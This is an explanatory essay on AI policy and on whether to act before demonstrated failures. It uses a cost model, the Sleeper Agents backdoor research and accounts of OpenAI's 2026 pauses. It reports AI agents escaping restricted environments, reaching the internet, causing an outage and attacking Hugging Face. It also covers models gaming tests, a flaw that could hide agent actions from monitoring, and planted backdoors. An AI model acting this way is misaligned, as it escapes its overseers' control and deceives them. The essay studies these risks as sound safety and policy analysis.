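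The incidents of 2026 partly fit this prediction. Observers disagreed about whether the incidents showed dangerous models or badly configured tests, but OpenAI stopped training without waiting for them to agree. A warning may only need to convince the people who can act on it, which is easier within one company than among rival companies or governments. An organisation can also decide in advance which test result will make it stop.

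Waiting for a demonstrated failure is harder to justify when the harm would be irreversible. A company can learn from a deleted database, but nobody can repair a system after it has caused human extinction. Another reviewer of lc's post made the same point: "I wouldn't even want a proof-of-concept misaligned superintelligence!"

Acting early has risks too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts helped write or guide, calls the choice facing governments an "evidence dilemma". Acting too soon may entrench measures that don't work or do harm, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious damage. The report makes no policy recommendations, so it does not say which mistake is worse.

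There is reason to expect demonstrations of failure to come late. AI models now more often recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests, so testers could miss a dangerous ability before release. The evidence is strong for harms from AI-generated media, but for risks from future abilities it consists largely of theory, modelling and laboratory studies. Someone who counts only observed failures will therefore give most attention to risks that are already causing harm.

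### The dispute over evidence-based policy

The same disagreement divided AI researchers after California debated SB 1047, a bill to regulate the most powerful models. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, published on 24 September 2024, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues wrote that "highly committal" policy should require strong evidence of the risks it addresses, and warned that major legislation could otherwise do more harm than good. Governor Gavin Newsom also appealed to empirical evidence when he vetoed the bill.

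But the statement calls for action in the meantime, including more transparency from developers and early-warning systems that combine laboratory tests with reports of real harm. It also proposes a blueprint that pairs possible developments, such as a dangerous new ability, with responses. People who disagree about how likely a development is could still agree on what to do if it happened.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that a high standard of evidence favours inaction because the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, for example, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the causes. Some harms are much easier to measure than others, and there is no record of harms that have not happened before. Many of the researchers work for,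 or receive funding from, companies that new rules would affect. Casper and colleagues compared some calls for more evidence with the campaigns that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies used to delay regulation.

They also point out that five of the statement's 17 authors had ties to technology companies that it did not disclose. Readers had good reason to want this information, but the ties do not show that the argument is wrong.

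Casper and colleagues' most useful contribution is to distinguish substantive regulation from process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, and Casper and colleagues accept that poor understanding can be a reason to postpone it. Process regulation governs how developers work, for example by requiring them to register large models, admit outside assessors or report incidents. Poor understanding is a reason to adopt process rules, since these rules produce the missing evidence. By their count, the EU was the only one of seven jurisdictions to have enacted a requirement to report incidents by February 2025.

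The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest, since both want more transparency and monitoring. Casper and colleagues want governments to require these immediately, and think the extra paperwork would do negligible harm compared with the risks, though they argue for this estimate without measuring the harm. The other side also defines evidence fairly broadly. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) include prediction, modelling and adversarial testing as well as observed harm.

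### When waiting costs less than acting

Suppose a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening and would cost 1,000 units. A precaution that would certainly prevent it costs 5. A developer can pay for the precaution now, or wait and pay only after a warning. If the catastrophe is coming, a usable warning arrives in time with probability w. The expected cost of waiting is

0.02 × [(1 − w) × 1,000 + 5w] = 20 − 19.9w

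Acting now costs 5. Waiting has an expected cost of 20 if there is no chance of a warning, but only 0.1 if a warning is certain, because the developer will probably never have to buy the precaution. Waiting is therefore cheaper only if w, the chance of a warning, is above 15/19.9, or about 75%.

For any probability p, loss L and precaution cost c, waiting is cheaper when

w > (pL − c) / (p × (L − c))

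The table changes one assumption at a time. The last two rows need a slightly longer calculation.

| Assumption changed | Waiting is cheaper if w is above |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| Catastrophe has a 1% chance | 50% |
| Catastrophe has a 10% chance | 95% |
| Loss is 500 | 51% |
| Loss is 10,000 | 98% |
| Precaution costs 1 | 95% |
| Precaution costs 10 | 51% |
| Precaution works only half the time | 51% |
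| False warnings occur in 20% of harmless cases | 80% |

If the chance of catastrophe is below 0.5%, the precaution costs more than the expected loss, so waiting is cheaper even if no warning comes. When the possible loss is very large and the precaution is cheap, waiting makes sense only if a warning is almost certain. Waiting for demonstrated failures therefore works well for ordinary software bugs but badly for irreversible disasters.

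Narayanan and Kapoor, whom Casper and colleagues quote, would reject the 2% because they think nobody has the data to estimate such a probability. But a developer still has to choose whether to wait, and one who puts w at 50% and waits is acting as if the chance of catastrophe were below about 1%.

A warning is also usable only if a sign of trouble appears, someone notices it, and the people in charge act in time. If each step has a 90% chance of success given the one before, the probability of a usable warning, w, is only about 73%, and acting now is slightly better than waiting. At OpenAI in May 2026, a sign appeared and some staff noticed it, but the people in charge did not act in time.

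Process regulation could raise w. When w is 50%, the developer should buy the precaution for 5. If better monitoring raised w to 90%, waiting would cost about 2.1, so the monitoring would be worth up to the difference of 2.9.

### Models built to misbehave

Researchers can avoid waiting for an accident by building a small, contained version of the failure they fear. They call a model trained for this purpose a model organism, after the flies and mice that biologists study. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. The hidden behaviour persisted after they applied standard safety training.

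Such a model offers some of the benefits of a real failure at far lower risk. Researchers can study how the behaviour works and check whether a monitor catches it. They may also find that a feared problem is easy to fix.

Critics complain that these demonstrations prove too little. Hubinger and colleagues showed that safety training can fail to remove a behaviour that someone planted, but not that ordinary training would produce it. Critics also note that when a model learns the wrong goal in an experiment, it typically behaves in much the same way during training and afterwards, whereas the predicted disaster involves a model whose behaviour changes drastically.

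The more easily researchers could have produced a demonstration if the danger were not real, the less it should change anyone's mind. Suppose someone thinks there is a 2% chance that a danger is real, and an experiment would succeed 90% of the time if it is. If the experiment would also succeed 60% of the time when the danger is not real, a success raises the estimate only to 3%. If it would succeed just 1% of the time when the danger is not real, a success raises the estimate to 65%.

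A commenter on lc's post suggested repeating each demonstration in more realistic conditions and giving the people who predicted the failure no credit if it then disappears. This is a sensible test, but it can't cover the final step from a contained model to a more capable one that could do real damage.

### What the companies did in 2026

Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, which meant acting before a failure. In February 2026 it weakened that promise so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A blueprint of agreed responses has the same weakness if a company can rewrite its part when the response becomes expensive.

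OpenAI acted after failures, and it acted faster the second time.

| Sign of trouble | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|
| Late May: agents use a message board and reach the internet | Testing continued |
| Early July: agents cause an outage | Staff repaired the service and restarted the tests |
| 11 July: the attack on Hugging Face begins | Announced a training pause 38 days later |
| 20 September: a model in training gets limited internet access | Halted training of its most capable models almost at once |

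Heath (2026) reported on 18 August, in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, that OpenAI had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety. *Path to Astra*, OpenAI's account, says the company paused training aimed at products for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer.

OpenAI's September halt lasted 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. That matches the time between the incident and 1 October, when training resumed, so the company must have stopped very soon afterward. It probably reacted faster because it was already watching for this kind of failure. But the incident also shows that the summer's repairs were incomplete. As in lc's story, the next escape happened by a different route, a configuration error.

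Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. They found previously unknown flaws, which the company says it fixed. This was the best form of acting on demonstrated failures, since OpenAI looked for them deliberately and repaired them before resuming. In an earlier review, the outside organisations METR and Redwood had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all the ones affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reported in October that the two organisations had not verified this.

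During the halt, on 28 September, OpenAI also published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. This rule would reverse the norm by requiring developers to argue that a run is safe, instead of leaving critics to show that it is dangerous. But OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and was still working on a framework when it resumed training three days after publishing the paper.

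Some changes outlasted the pauses. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November, set out protections for research, internal use and public release. IT之家 reports that OpenAI no longer connects the environments where it trains frontier models to the live internet, and that a new control system can stop research models from producing output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI also said it was introducing safety cases and its new measures would slow releases. A permanent block on internet access protects against more kinds of mistake than repairing each escape route does.

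Promises about outside scrutiny held up less well. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. On 16 November, the company signed agreements with four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the pledge. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

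The incidents were only one reason for these steps. OpenAI said the assessments also supported its commitments under a White House agreement, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. California had sued the company that week, alleging 80 incidents showed a "loss of control". The failures probably helped create this pressure, but nobody can tell how much OpenAI would have done without that pressure.

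By December, OpenAI was asking the whole industry to act before the next failure. *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026), from the Ukrainian news outlet РБК-Україна, describes its proposal that developers show they have adequate safeguards before crossing each new threshold of capability. OpenAI favours measuring progress towards those thresholds with perplexity, an average score for how well a model predicts text, combined with other tests. Developers would then need separate evidence of safety, beginning with proof that they can monitor the model's behaviour well enough. OpenAI wants common rules so that careful companies don't lose business to careless ones, the same competitive problem that had led Anthropic to weaken its promise in February. As of 1 December, the proposal did not bind other developers.
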